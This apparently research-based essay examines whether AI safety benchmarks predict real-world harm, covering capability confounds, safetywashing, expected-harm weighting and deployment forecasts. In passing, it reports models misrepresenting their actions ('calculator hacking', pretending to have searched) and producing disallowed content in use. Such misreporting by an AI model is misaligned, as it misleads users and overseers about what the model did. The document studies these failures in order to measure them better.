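A model can also look safe on agent tests because it lacks the ability to complete the harmful tasks. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that AgentHarm's main score measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, while a separate judge records refusals. An agent that attempts a harmful task and fails therefore gets a good safety score. Among the 18 models compared in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm but had the second-lowest score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so its safety score may partly reflect limited ability.

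*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) points out that in chat, too, failing to refuse isn't the same as giving a harmful answer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that judges of refusal and judges of harmfulness could lead to different conclusions about the same fine-tuned models.

Even tests of similar behaviour may not agree closely. AgentHarm and a set of StrongReject jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.72, but resampling the developers gave a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97, so the true relationship could be anything from weak to nearly perfect.

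### Scores that track capability

Two safety tests can also agree because both reward general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), an early paper to draw attention to this problem, combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score, which captured 71% of the variance. It then correlated this score with scores on safety benchmarks, all arranged so that higher meant safer.

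| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (Bio) | Lacking knowledge that could help make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

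Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They recommend that makers of new safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability.

When safety scores correlate highly with capability scores, they add little to what the capability scores already show. That doesn't make the safety benchmark worthless, since a model that knows more may really repeat fewer falsehoods. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

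Later work supports the finding for some kinds of safety. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal and over-refusal were exceptions to the general pattern. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

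The choice of metric also matters. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a correlation of 0.71 across 20 models between general knowledge, measured by MMLU, and accuracy on R-Judge, averaged over safe and unsafe records of agents' actions. The correlation between MMLU scores and the share of safe records that a model recognized as safe was only 0.16, although it had been 0.85 in the first nine models tested. R-Judge's headline metric has a more basic fault, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score higher on it than five of the 21 models tested.

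Refusal scales leave out how capable a model is, and a more capable model can do more damage when it complies with a harmful request.

### What expected harm depends on

For harm that results from users' requests, the expected total is

H = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ × hᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often users make request *i*, pᵢ is the chance that the model complies, sᵢ is the severity of the harm if it occurs, and hᵢ is how much the model's compliance raises the chance that it occurs. A model's position on a refusal scale is informative only about pᵢ. The formula leaves out harm from wrongful refusals and from agents that act without being asked.

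Suppose two models, A and B, each receive 10,000 requests for help with phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) and 10 requests for help with a dangerous pathogen. Both comply 2% of the time with each kind of request, but model B is more capable. Severity is in arbitrary units.

| Request | Number | Severity | Help from A | Help from B | Expected harm, A | Expected harm, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
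| Phishing | 10,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 10 | 20 |
| Pathogen | 10 | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 2 | 200 |
| Total | 10,010 | | | | 12 | 220 |

Models A and B comply equally often, so they would score as equally safe on a refusal test, but B's expected harm is 18 times A's. B would have to comply with only 0.11% of requests to match A's expected harm.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. It multiplies a benchmark failure rate by prevalence and severity, but has no separate term for how much the model helps. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of pass-or-fail outcomes. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels, for example with earlier research or an industry standard.

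Weighting failures by the frequency of requests alone can separate models with similar scores. Yu and colleagues took each model's rate of failing to refuse in AIR-Bench 2024 and multiplied it by how common four kinds of request were in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024, had overall refusal rates of 84.7% and 84.4%. Adding up the results for the four kinds of request gives about 12 failures to refuse per 1,000 user requests for Sonnet and 20 for Opus. Most of the gap comes from sexual content, which made up 5.9% of WildChat. The gap would be smaller if sexual content were counted as much less serious than violence or self-harm.

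### Failures too rare for an average

Suppose an update doubles model B's compliance with pathogen requests, from 2% to 4%. Its overall compliance rate rises from 2.000% to 2.002%, while its expected harm rises from 220 to 420. No test of a practical size could detect the change in the overall rate, because a random sample of 1,000 requests would include, on average, one about a pathogen.

Testers can get round this by testing dangerous requests separately and weighting the results by how often such requests occur. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggest this kind of sampling for failures that rarely appear in ordinary conversations. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Testers would need about 30 million conversations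 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing dangerous requests separately helps only if testers know which requests to include.

Severity can also have rare extremes. Yu and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 1,000 daily users would incur roughly $10,000 a year in copyright liability, though they stress that the figure is only illustrative. They base it on a typical court award of about $32,000, which is an average on a logarithmic scale and so gives little weight to the largest awards. If the logarithms of the awards follow a normal distribution, the spread that Yu and colleagues report implies that the ordinary average, and therefore the expected liability, is about 13 times as large.

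### Forecasts checked against real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared safety forecasts with what models did in use. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. One forecast used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other used deployment simulation, in which the new model writes the next response in a representative sample of recent conversations.

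The first test was whether each method could predict if a problem would become more or less common in the next version. It covered 27 such changes, across nine kinds of disallowed content and three new versions.

| Forecast | Correct, all 27 changes | Correct, 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging Prompts | 16 | 7 |
| Deployment simulation | 20 | 12 |

If the changes were independent, tossing a coin for each one would get at least 16 of the 27 right about 22% of the time, and at least 20 right about 1% of the time. The result for Challenging Prompts is therefore weak evidence that such a test predicts changes in use.

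Three of its six misses on the larger changes were ties in which both versions passed every extremism prompt. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 tied in this way, yet the rate of extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses. In other misses, failures on the prompts and the rate in use moved in opposite directions. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures on sexual-content prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in use rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. Deployment simulation also wrongly predicted a fall.

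The test also did not show which problems were most common. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the violence prompts and 6.7% of the sexual-content prompts, but in use, sexual content was eight times as common as violence.

For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour no better overall than the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates had hardly changed. Among the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's prediction was closer for eight.

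The simulation's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

The study covers one developer's models, so it offers no direct evidence about comparisons between developers. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real responses, so any consistent errors it made would affect both. The study counted bad responses and did not measure harm to people.

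### Tracking versions of one system

Some of these problems shrink when a developer uses a narrow scale only to compare successive versions of the same product, because the users, their requests and the surrounding safeguards may change little. If the new version complies half as often with every kind of harmful request, and its help is no more useful, expected harm falls by half. The developer doesn't need to know how common or severe each harm is.

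The argument is sound as long as those conditions hold, but new versions are usually more capable. If a new version's help is twice as effective, it must comply half as often to keep expected harm the same.

Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation in misbehaviour rates during a single model's deployment was larger than the typical change between successive versions. Updates to system prompts and other adjustments may explain some of the variation within a deployment.

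The weak record of Challenging Prompts also counts against this defence, which depends on predicting changes between versions. A fixed set of difficult prompts can still flag possible problems, since new failures on it deserve investigation. But recent, representative conversations are a better basis for claiming that a new version is as safe as the old one in ordinary use.

### What would justify wider use

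Most benchmarks come with little evidence of this kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds. Only 53.4% came with evidence that they measured what they were meant to, and 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Among the safety benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review, 81% tested only known, predefined risks and 68% used single-turn exchanges.

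Both reviews recommend practical improvements. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- define what the benchmark measures
- keep unrelated skills from affecting the score
- choose representative items
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- check for contamination
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse errors
- justify the benchmark's validity

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, including weighting failures by how common they are in real use, basing severity on an established framework, and adding a safety margin when extrapolating to deployment. A benchmark could follow them all and still predict harm badly, so someone has to check its predictions.

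A convincing check would cover models from several developers. Before each release, researchers would publish the model's position on the scale and the rate of each kind of misbehaviour implied by that position. After the release, they would measure those rates in real conversations, using a different judge from the one that scored the test. The scale should predict the measured rates better than the previous version's rates do, and better than a capability score does. If the scale picked the safer of two models 65% of the time, a study would need about 67 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of showing that it beats a coin toss. Comparisons that share a model aren't independent, so a real study would need more.

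Outside researchers could do part of this with public data. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5-series models write new responses to 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The results correctly predicted which of two models would do better in use 63.9% of the time. Researchers could run the same conversations through models from different developers, but they would need the models' real misbehaviour rates to check the predictions.

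Misbehaviour rates reflect only how often people make harmful requests and how often the model complies. To measure how much the model helps, researchers need experiments in which people attempt a task with and without it. For the most dangerous tasks, they would have to use harmless substitutes, and experts would have to judge how far the results apply to the real tasks.
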